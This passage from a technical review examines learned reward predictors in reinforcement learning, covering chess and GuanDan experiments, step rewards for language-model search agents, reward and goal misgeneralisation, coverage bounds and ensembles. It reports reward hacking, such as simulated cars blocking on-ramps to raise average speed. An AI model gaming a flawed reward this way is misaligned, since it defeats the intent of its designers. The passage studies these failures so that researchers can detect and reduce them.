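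Yet models trained with the dense reward also levelled off at 25 to 30% accuracy, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct. Players or programs rated 1800, a strong club level, solve about two-thirds of such puzzles. The reward network was far more accurate than the models it trained, so its errors are unlikely to have caused the plateau. Hwang and colleagues blame the models' poor knowledge of chess. Every model they tested scored 0% when asked to work out the position after one to five moves. None scored above 53.7% when choosing the better of two moves, where guessing would give 50%. Training two of the models first on 1,000 explanations written by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, didn't raise the plateau.

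These models were small for their time, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the plateau isn't a limit on language models in general. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that o3 solved 55.6% of a different set of puzzles.

Liu and colleagues also tested how finely a reward should distinguish between moves. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on examples of chess reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. The main version mostly rewarded choosing one of Stockfish's three best moves, with smaller rewards for choosing a legal move and for formatting the answer correctly. The alternative rewarded each legal move by its rank, from nearly 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, plus a small format reward. The table shows how often each player chose one of the three best moves when given a list of legal ones.

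| Player | Chose a top-three move |
|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 14.8% |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 23.4% |
| Model trained on the rank reward | 12.7% |
| Model trained mainly on the top-three reward | 40.2% |

The comparison is imperfect because the rank version trained on 10,000 positions and the main version on 56,000. But a shorter training run would not normally leave a model worse than it was at the start. The rewards also came directly from Stockfish, so errors in a learned predictor can't explain the decline.

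Liu and colleagues suspect that learning to rank every move is unnecessary and may discourage the model from looking for the best ones. Ranks also don't show how much better one move is than another. With 30 legal moves, the best gets a reward of about 0.97 and the second best about 0.93, even if the first wins the game and the second loses it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hwang and colleagues also tried rewarding ranks and got about the same accuracy as with win probabilities. When Liu and colleagues tried a sparser reward, given only for top-three moves and without the smaller rewards for legality and format, training collapsed.

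### Match progress in GuanDan

The chess experiments used a near-expert network to evaluate single moves. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (Zou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original idea by testing a predictor that learned from match results and then supplied part of the training signal.

GuanDan is a card game for two teams of two. A match has about 12 rounds on average, and in each round a team moves up by one, two or three levels. The levels are public and eventually decide the match. Moving up one level may matter little early in the match but a great deal near the end. A match-win predictor can reflect this difference, unlike a fixed reward per level.

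Zou and colleagues collected 2,000 complete matches in which a fixed agent played itself. They used 1,411 to fit the predictor, 199 to calibrate it and 390 to test it. Calibration adjusts the estimates so that, for example, teams given a 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. The predictor was a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, and used 27 features of the public match state. They then froze the predictor.

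The predictor's signal contained some information about the match, but not much. On the test matches, the predictor gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen eventual winner than to a randomly chosen eventual loser about 75% of the time. Its estimates differed from the observed win rates by about 5 percentage points on average. In a separate test, the researchers checked whether how a level gain relates to the final result depends on the match situation. Allowing for this reduced the prediction loss from 0.5446 to 0.5398, a small but statistically reliable improvement. Two other measures of prediction quality did not reliably improve.

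The baseline agent learned to predict a label for each action and then chose the action with the highest prediction. The label was the number of levels gained or lost in the round, plus 1 if the team eventually won the match or minus 1 if it lost. The modified agent's label also included the change in the predicted chance of winning over the round:

$$G = \text{level gain} + \text{match result} + \beta\left(\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}\right)$$

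Suppose a team gains two levels in a match it later wins. The baseline label is 2 + 1 = 3. The researchers eventually selected a version with β of about 2, so if the team's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the new label is about 3 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.2. A constant then rescales the labels. The added term resembles potential-based shaping, but because of how it enters the label, the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply.

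For each comparison, the researchers trained one agent with the extra term and one without it. Both started from the same agent and used the same network, training settings and number of matches. The two agents then played pairs of matches, with the same conditions in both matches but the teams swapped. Each pair counted as +1 if the agent trained with the extra term won both matches, −1 if it lost both and 0 if each agent won one. An average of 0 means the agents are equally strong.

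The researchers used five initial comparisons to choose the size of the extra term. They then tested the selected agent from one run against its baseline on 1,000 new pairs of matches. The agent won both matches in 293 pairs, lost both in 150 and split the other 557. Its average score was +0.143 per pair (95% interval 0.103 to 0.183), which corresponds to winning 57.2% of individual matches.

That interval accounts for luck in the test matches but not in training. A new training run with different random choices might produce a weaker agent. The researchers therefore ran five more comparisons under a plan fixed in advance, and the modified agent did worse in all five.

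| Training runs | Average effect | 95% interval | Positive runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | +0.034 | −0.080 to 0.147 | 3 of 5 |
| Five replications | −0.056 | −0.083 to −0.030 | 0 of 5 |
| All ten | −0.030 | −0.084 to 0.025 | 3 of 10 |

The replications alone suggest that the extra term was harmful. All ten runs together are consistent with moderate harm or a slight benefit. The first two averages would combine to −0.011, so the pooled figure probably uses later retests of the first five runs. The selected agent really was better than its baseline, but its success poorly predicted the result of another training run.

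Zou and colleagues found no simple explanation for why the extra term helped in some runs and hurt in others. The predictor was about equally accurate in both. Longer training didn't seem to resolve the question either. Both kinds of agent became stronger than the one they started from, but neither consistently outperformed the other. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the progress values so that the values no longer matched their original rounds. Agents trained on the true values scored 0.032 lower than agents trained on the shuffled ones, with an interval from −0.182 to 0.117. With only five runs per condition, this test could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

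The study shows that a predictor can pass an accuracy test without reliably improving the agent. It covers only one game, one learning algorithm and a rather simple predictor, so it doesn't show that match-win predictors generally fail as training signals.

### Why a forecast is not credit for an action

A rise in the predicted chance of winning during a round doesn't identify what caused it. The cards, the partner's play, the opponents' mistakes and the agent's own choices all affect the estimate.

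To give an action credit, a trainer needs to know what difference it made:

$$\text{credit}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\text{result} \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[\text{result} \mid s, \text{usual play}]$$

The first term is the expected result after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and the second is the expected result if the agent plays as it usually does. Suppose a team has excellent cards and its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6 during a round, but would have risen to 0.7 if one of its players had not wasted a strong card. Wasting the card reduced the team's chance by 0.1, but the progress signal still rewards that play for the rise of 0.1.

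In the GuanDan experiment, every action that a team took in a round received the same extra reward. The recorded matches contained about 97 decisions per round across the four players, so a brilliant play and a blunder could get the same extra reward as dozens of routine plays. An agent can still learn which actions tend to precede good results, but this takes many rounds of data. A more accurate prediction of the match result would still give all of a team's actions in a round the same reward.

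The extra term also gave the agent little that it couldn't already learn. The baseline label included the match result, and the agent could see the teams' levels, so it could learn when a level mattered most. Zou and colleagues hoped that an explicit progress signal would make this easier to learn from a limited number of matches. Testing the predictor's accuracy can't show whether it does, because that depends on how the agent learns.

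The predictor's estimates can also go out of date as the agent changes. Zou and colleagues found no sign that this explained the differences between their runs, but the risk is another reason not to treat accuracy on old matches as proof that the predictor will help in training.

### Rewarding a language model's searches

Training language-model agents to research questions poses a similar problem. An agent may search and open dozens of pages before answering. If only the final answer earns a reward, a useful search in a failed attempt is penalized as much as the mistake that caused the failure. Zou and colleagues cite several methods that instead reward each step for raising the estimated chance of a good outcome.

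Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a frozen copy of the language model to measure progress. After each search or other tool call, they calculate how probable the copy finds the correct answer, given everything the agent has read so far. They then turn this probability into a distance *d*, which is the negative of the answer's average log-probability plus a small constant. The basic reward for a tool call is

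$$\log\frac{d_{\text{before}}}{d_{\text{after}}}$$

Reducing the distance from 4 to 2 gives a reward of 0.69, and so does reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1. Reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so repeating searches that add nothing doesn't increase the total. Tao and colleagues also give each call some credit for progress made in the next two calls, because a search may help only when the agent opens one of the results. This credits early steps more accurately, but the terms no longer cancel exactly.

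The agent still received a reward for a correct final answer. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0 across four research benchmarks with the added step rewards, and 29.5 when the same algorithm used only the final reward. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1 with the step rewards and 32.5 without them. The step rewards raised scores on all four benchmarks for both models.

Step rewards helped only in moderation, however. On one benchmark, the smaller model's score rose from 33.6 to 35.6 as the researchers increased the weight on the step rewards, then fell to 31.1 at the highest weight. Spreading credit over too many later steps lowered the score to 28.9, below the 30.0 achieved without step rewards. These additional tests used single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

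Two advantages may help explain why TRACE had better results than the GuanDan predictor. It evaluates each tool call separately, so less happens between estimates, and the correct answer doesn't depend on an opponent's play. But Tao and colleagues need that answer to calculate the rewards, so their method makes rewards denser in scored training and can't by itself provide them for unscored practice.

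Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, drop the need for correct answers. Their method, SIOP, has the model attempt each question several times and groups the final answers by meaning. A group gets more weight if it contains more of the answers and if the retrieved text supports it. For an attempt that ends in group *c*, the reward for one step is

$$w_c\left[\log p(c \mid \text{after}) - \log p(c \mid \text{before})\right]$$

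Here *w_c* is the group's weight, and *p* is the model's estimated support for that answer. If the weight is 0.6 and a search raises the support from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42. The final step also receives a reward based on the group's weight.

On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with SIOP gave exactly the right answer 36.0% of the time on average. The best comparison method that also used no correct answers in training reached 35.3%, and a standard method that used them reached 37.1%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 38.8%, 37.7% and 38.8%. Removing the step rewards from SIOP lowered the smaller model's average from 36.0% to 34.6%. Hu and colleagues report one score per method and don't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller model's lead of 0.7 percentage points is weak evidence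 that SIOP is better.

Unlike TRACE, SIOP can supply rewards in unscored practice. But it can reinforce a common mistake, just as rewarding the model's most frequent answer can. The check against the retrieved text offers some protection, but if the model retrieves misleading pages and repeatedly draws the same wrong conclusion from them, both the number of matching answers and the apparent evidence will favour the error.

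## When the predictor learns the wrong rule

A reward predictor can be accurate on match data and still have learned the wrong rule, because several rules usually fit the same scores and the scores alone don't determine which one the network learns. The mistake shows up only where the rules disagree, and practice may contain many such situations. Fitting the training data but applying the wrong rule in new situations is called *reward misgeneralisation*. The fault exists before any agent trains on the predictor, so researchers can look for it in advance.

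### Two rules that fit the same data

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found an example in a simulated robot that feeds a patient. They trained a network on comparisons between recorded attempts, most of which brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. Suppose we measure the spoon's position in centimetres, with positive numbers in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and negative numbers behind it. The network should reward positions closer to zero, but a rule that rewards lower numbers fits attempts from the front equally well. The network learned something close to that rule, so it rewarded moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

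This network had picked the better attempt in 97.6% of held-out comparisons. Those comparisons couldn't expose the error, because most of the attempts in them also came from the front.

A few informative examples may not be enough to correct the rule. If one transition in a thousand distinguishes two rules, and the wrong rule is off by 1 there, the mistake adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error. Training can easily stop with an error of that size.

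*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that the rule a network learns depends partly on chance, such as its random starting weights, and partly on its *inductive bias*, the kinds of pattern it learns most readily. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes a bias towards simple patterns, including *spurious features*, which accompany the right answer in the training data without determining it. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise insects by the leaves behind them.

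### A reward for making the goal disappear

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, fitted networks directly to the true reward, so mistaken human judgements could not explain any errors, as they might when a reward is learned from people. They used ordinary regression, as a trainer would with match scores, on data from an expert agent's play.

The first environment was a small grid, shown to the network as an 11-by-11-pixel greyscale image. The agent earned 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. In each episode, the goal was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The predictor received one image from before the agent's move and one from after. The correct rule uses both images, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent now covers it.

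To find out what the network was using, Michaud and colleagues made *saliency maps*, which showed how much the predicted reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. The prediction depended mainly on the second image and hardly on the first, so the network could not be applying the correct rule. They guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in the second image and 1 otherwise.

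In the original environment, both rules always give the same answer because there is only one goal, and it disappears from view exactly when the agent stands on it. To tell the rules apart, Michaud and colleagues made *counterfactual inputs*, artificial examples that might never occur in normal play.

| Hand-made situation | Correct reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
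| Two goals, with the agent reaching one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent reaching one | 1 | Negative |

The first two results confirmed the guess, and the third refined it, because a simple check for a visible goal would have given 0. The network seems to have started from a positive reward and subtracted something for visible goals.

### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues then fitted predictors to two Atari games, where the reward was 1 for scoring and 0 otherwise. The networks received the four latest frames. Single pixels matter less in these images, so the researchers blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed.

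In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball usually had the largest effect, which makes sense because a ball far from the bricks cannot score. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display had the most consistent effect. A change in the display's pixels was enough to show that the player had scored, so the network could detect this without interpreting the digits.

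The difference arises because Seaquest updates its score display at the same step as the reward, while Breakout updates its display one step later. The displayed score therefore didn't help the network predict Breakout's rewards, and the network had to use something else.

When the researchers removed the score display, the Breakout predictor still gave the right rewards at the right times, but the Seaquest predictor became much noisier. Unscored practice could easily cause the same failure, because a practice game may have no score display or one that never changes.

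### How much harm the wrong rule did

The faulty gridworld predictor was still a good training signal. Michaud and colleagues used it in a new environment with goals in both corners, where it output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere, instead of the true rewards of 1 and 0. Yet in both the old and new environments, policies trained on the predicted reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. This is probably because reaching a goal still earned more predicted reward than staying away from it, so the best policy stayed the same, as it did with the changed video backgrounds.

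The Atari results are harder to interpret. The table shows the true returns of policies trained for 10 million steps. All the predictors had been fitted with the score displayed.

| Environment | Trained on true reward | Trained on predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout with score | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout without score | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest with score | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest without score | 934.0 | 540.0 |

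Michaud and colleagues describe the two Seaquest policies trained on predicted rewards as somewhat comparable. Removing the score lowered the return by 24%, even though the predictor had lost its main source of information. With true rewards, removing the score lowered the return by 47%, so the 24% drop is not good evidence that the noisy predictions did any harm. The table does not report variation between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

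Even before the score was removed, agents trained on the predictors in both games earned only about 40% of the return that agents trained on true rewards did. The Breakout predictor appeared to follow the right object, but that was not enough to make it a good reward.

The wrong rule that was harmless in the two-goal gridworld could fail completely in another environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that deletes every goal when the agent touches it. The learned rule would reward the agent for touching the object, since no goal would then be visible, but the true return would be 0. They didn't build this environment, but in the hand-made test the predictor had already output nearly 1 when there was no goal.

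### What saliency maps can and cannot show

A saliency map shows which parts of the input a network is sensitive to, but not what rule it applies. The Seaquest map highlighted the score display but did not show whether the network read the number or only detected a change. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used such maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommended using the maps to form hypotheses. Michaud and colleagues used theirs this way, then tested the rule with hand-made inputs.

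Plausible explanations often fail such tests. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) studied networks that score language models' answers. If an explanation is right that a feature raises the score, adding that feature to the lower-scoring of two answers should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score. Explanations written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, passed both tests 35 to 38% of the time. Explanations from a model trained on the results of earlier tests passed more often, but still less than half the time. The edits may have caused some failures, since it is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others.

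Knowing the learned rule may not be enough to predict how a policy trained on it will behave. Large changes in the predictor's outputs can leave the best policy the same, while a small change, such as swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states, can lead to a different policy. Michaud and colleagues found that their methods flagged many changes that did little harm. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) addresses part of this problem by converting a learned reward into a simpler but equivalent one before displaying it. The simplified rewards were often much easier to understand.

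### The right reward and the wrong aim

An agent can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

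Checking how the reward function scores the bad behaviour distinguishes the two failures. CoinRun's reward function correctly gives nothing to an agent that runs past the coin, so the policy is at fault. The gridworld predictor would give a high reward for deleting the goals, so the reward is wrong. Both failures can occur together, because a policy may learn the wrong aim from a predictor that is already faulty.

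A value estimate can misgeneralise even when the true reward is available. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent's estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that adding or removing the coin made no detectable difference. A match-win predictor also estimates a value, so it could make the same kind of mistake. The policy had learned yet another rule. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimated value was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it in all 114 cases. Examining the value estimate would not have revealed what the policy would do.

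The distinction affects what further training can fix. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, because the true reward corrected the agent in those levels. Unscored practice has no true reward to correct the agent, however varied the situations are.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare corrections may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 1% of training situations distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that settles for nearly the best return may never remove it. They propose repeatedly training on the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. They prove that an idealised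 version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation, although the versions they tested still sometimes failed. The method needs a reliable reward in the chosen situations, which a predictor with the wrong rule can't provide, so in practice-match learning those situations would have to be scored matches.

### Separating intended features from spurious ones

The evidence on which features a network will prefer is mixed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained over 100 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then tested them with new pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both studies concern policies trained on correct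 rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about reward predictors.

Recent methods therefore add information that the original scores or demonstrations lack. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds the reason for each judgement. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red, so size and colour explained the judgements equally well. The researchers then swapped the colours.

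Their method represents each attempt as a list of numbers, φ, and the stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", as another list, ψ. It then splits the attempt into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\text{reason}} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\text{rest}} = \phi - \phi_{\text{reason}}$$

If φ is (3, 4) and ψ is (1, 0), the first part is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). In the stricter of two versions, training makes the first part account for the judgement and pushes the remainder to contribute the same reward to both attempts. Colour should then end up in the remainder, where it can't affect which attempt gets the higher reward.

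The table shows how often networks that saw camera images preferred the correct attempt at picking up a cube. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the added tasks used a larger, blue cube.

| Training data | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Picking only, no reasons | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 87.0% | 16.7% |
| Two tasks, with reasons | 98.0% | 70.7% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 86.7% | 53.3% |
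| Four tasks, with reasons | 98.0% | 96.0% |

A score of 16.7% is much worse than guessing, which suggests that the network was mostly choosing by colour. More varied tasks helped even without reasons, but reasons helped considerably more. These conditions are favourable because a program generated all the judgements and reasons, and each reason named the correct feature, whereas people's reasons may be vague or wrong.

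Another approach is to specify which inputs should not matter. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a language model to choose the relevant inputs from an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". They then change each irrelevant input at random and penalise the network if its predicted reward changes:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_j (1 - m_j)\left|\hat R(s^{(j)}) - \hat R(s)\right|$$

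Here *m_j* is 1 if input *j* is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and *s*^(*j*) is the state with only that input changed. If moving an irrelevant table changes the predicted reward from 0.5 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.2. A comparison method that used the instructions without this penalty needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well. Deleting the inputs that the language model labeled irrelevant worked poorly, because some of them were useful. With a penalty, the network can still use such an input if the demonstrations strongly support it. A trainer could add the same penalty to the squared error of a predictor fitted to match scores.

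*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward unchanged and translates new situations into familiar ones. If a robot has learned to pack a paintbrush, a language model infers that the person wants to pack art supplies. The system then treats modelling clay like the paintbrush, but not a toothbrush, despite its similar name and shape. In all four simulated tasks, this method identified the preferred behaviour more often than matching objects by appearance or name. However, the reward is reliable only if the language model infers the intention correctly, and the system doesn't ask for help when it is uncertain.

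A robot can also ask for the missing information. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people keep the features they care about consistent, so its robot looks for features that vary widely between a person's demonstrations. Wide variation may mean that a feature doesn't matter, or that the person found it hard to control. The robot therefore explains what it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address it. It recovered the intended reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random ones.

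## How optimisation exploits a predictor's errors

A wrong rule learned by the predictor does no harm until an agent acts on it. An agent learns to do whatever earns the most predicted reward, and it can earn a lot by finding situations where the prediction is too high. The harm depends on where the errors are as well as how large they are, so a predictor with a tiny average error can still ruin a policy.

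### When small errors stay small

Suppose the predicted reward is never more than ε away from the true reward, whatever the state and action. Take any policy and add up its discounted rewards twice, once with the true rewards and once with the predicted ones. The two totals can differ by at most ε at the first step, γε at the second, γ²ε at the third, and so on:

$$\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

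Let *V*(π) be a policy's true expected return and V̂(π) its predicted one. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best policy for the predictor. Then

$$V(\pi^*) \le \hat V(\pi^*) + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} \le \hat V(\hat\pi) + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} \le V(\hat\pi) + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The outer steps use the limit just derived, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher predicted return than π̂. An agent that finds the best policy for the predictor therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2, in a task where rewards between 0 and 1 could add up to 100.

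The 2 is there because the predictor can underrate the best policy and overrate a worse one. If repeating one action earns 0.51 per step and repeating another earns 0.49, a predictor that is off by 0.01 on each can output 0.50 for both. An agent that repeats the worse action then loses 0.02 per step, for a total loss of exactly 2.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) treats this as part of a more general result about learning in an imperfect copy of an environment. Errors in simulating what happens next can distort a policy's estimated return much more than errors in the reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 changes the estimated return by at most 1, while a simulation that misplaces 1% of the probability at every step can change it by almost 50. For the same simulation error, the older version of the result gave a limit of 99 out of a possible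 100, which rules out very little.

*Approximate Planning*, a set of lecture notes, adds a term to the limit on the loss for agents that don't find the best policy for the predictor. The term equals the predicted return the agent failed to earn. As long as the predictor is accurate everywhere, more thorough training can only lower this limit.

### Why match data do not give this guarantee

The guarantee depends on the predictor's largest error in any situation, but match data can show errors only in situations that came up in matches. If practice takes place in the same environment, the error in a policy's predicted return depends on the reward errors averaged over the situations that policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them.

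To relate this average to the one measured on match data, let *d*_data(*s*, *a*) be the share of the data in which the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Let *d*_π(*s*, *a*) be the corresponding share of the new policy's visits, with later visits discounted. Then

$$\sum_{s,a} d_\pi |\hat R - R| = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi}{d_{\text{data}}}\, d_{\text{data}} |\hat R - R| \le C \sum_{s,a} d_{\text{data}} |\hat R - R|$$

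where *C* is the largest value of *d*_π/*d*_data. This ratio measures *coverage*, or how far the training data include the situations that the policy will visit. Suppose the average error on match data is 0.001. If *C* is 10, the average error on the policy's visits is at most 0.01. If *C* is 1,000, it could be as high as 1. If the policy visits a situation that never occurs in the data, *C* is infinite and there is no limit. Held-out matches have the same gaps.

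For example, suppose an agent can walk between 1,000 states and stay in any of them, and each state appears equally often in the match data. The predictor is exactly right in 999 states, the best of which has a reward of 0.9. In the remaining state, it predicts a reward of 1 but the true reward is 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.001. But the policy that maximises predicted reward is to walk to that state and stay there, where the agent receives a true reward of 0 per step instead of 0.9. The agent then spends almost all its time in a state that makes up a thousandth of the data, so *C* is about 1,000 and the mean squared error over the states it visits rises from 0.001 to about 1.

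The opposite mistake would do much less harm. If the last state's true reward were 1 and its predicted reward 0, the agent would stay in the state worth 0.9 and lose only 0.1 per step. Optimisation pushes the policy towards overestimated states, whereas an underestimate reduces reward by at most the difference between the best option and the one the agent takes instead.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build coverage into their definition of a proxy. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some ordinary policy, the base policy, visits. If optimising the proxy then gives less true reward than the base policy earned, they call this *reward hacking*. It happened in all five environments they tested:

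| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a short total commuting time, and the proxy is a high average speed. The two go together in ordinary traffic, but the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so observing ordinary traffic would not have revealed that average speed can be high while total commuting time is long. Only the language-model experiment used a learned reward.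 The others used hand-written proxies, so they show how optimisation can exploit a flawed reward, but not how often learned rewards are flawed.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy,

$$\text{true improvement} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here *r* is the correlation, and χ² is the average of *d*_π/*d*_base − 1 over the new policy's visits. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy improvement of 1 standard deviation and a χ² of 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.63 standard deviations. But if the base policy visits 1,000 states equally often and the new policy spends all its time in one of them, χ² is 999. The formula then guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than about 14 standard deviations. It doesn't apply to a policy that visits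 any state the base policy never visits.

### Selecting the luckiest prediction

A predictor can mislead an agent even if its errors follow no pattern. Suppose 100 options are equally good, and the prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The option with the highest prediction is no better than the rest, but its prediction is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 10 options the excess is about 1.5 standard deviations, and with 10,000 it is about 3.9. Searching more options therefore raises the highest predicted reward without finding a better option.

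*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Noise in a measured score averages out if the agent repeats an action many times, but a frozen predictor makes the same error each time, so the problem persists.

Selection is less wasteful when some options really are better. Suppose the true rewards *X* and the errors *Z* are independent and normally distributed around zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that an option with a predicted reward of x̂ is then worth, on average,

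$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, an option predicted to be worth 3 is worth 1.5 on average. The agent gains half as much as predicted, but it still does better by choosing options with higher predictions. Noise of this kind therefore doesn't make the true reward fall. True reward falls only if the errors are unusually large or common among the options with the highest predictions, as in the example with 1,000 states.

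### Training a new agent on a finished reward

Researchers often judge a learned reward by the performance of the agent trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used a stricter test called *relearning*. They froze the learned reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch and measured how much true reward the new agent earned.

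Their networks learned from synthetic preferences instead of scores. A program looked at two short recordings of the first agent's behaviour and chose one at random, with better odds for the one with the higher total true reward:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, it chose the better recording 73% of the time. The researchers fitted the reward network to these choices, trained the first agent on the network's output, collected new recordings and repeated the cycle.

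In one experiment, McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, with a true reward mainly for moving forward. They learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons but varied the first agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. When the first agent trained for longer, it earned more true reward but the new agents earned less, so anyone who tested only the first agent would have preferred the learned rewards that worked worst for training new agents.

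The recordings may explain this. In an example with 8 million steps of training, nearly all the recordings showed the robot doing well, while with 1 million steps they ranged more evenly from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the longer-trained rewards fitted good running closely but gave poor guidance on how to get there. A new agent needs that guidance most, because it starts with random movements. This is still a coverage problem, but the new agent may fail because it never learns to run, even if the reward doesn't overrate any state.

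In the second experiment, the problem did seem to be false attractions. The agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and earned reward for staying in the "inside" room. The first agent soon spent most of its time there, so the recordings contained little from the other room, and the network's predictions for that room were largely arbitrary. It predicted high rewards for some squares there, errors that McKinney and colleagues call *reward delusions*.

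Relearning used nearly optimal policies calculated for the frozen reward, so the new agent would exploit any delusion that increased its total predicted reward. With a single reward network, some of these policies did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse and scored close to nothing. The first agent was probably safer because its reward was still changing, so if it had moved towards a delusion, new recordings from there could have corrected the network.

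McKinney and colleagues then replaced the single network with an *ensemble* of five, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, and used their average output as the reward. Every new agent now did at least as well as the corresponding first agent, while the first agents' performance hardly changed. Averaging helps because the networks' arbitrary outputs tend to differ. If one network outputs 15 for a worthless square and the other four output 0, the average is 3, which is well below the 10 that a good square is worth. Averaging would not help if all five networks made the same mistake.

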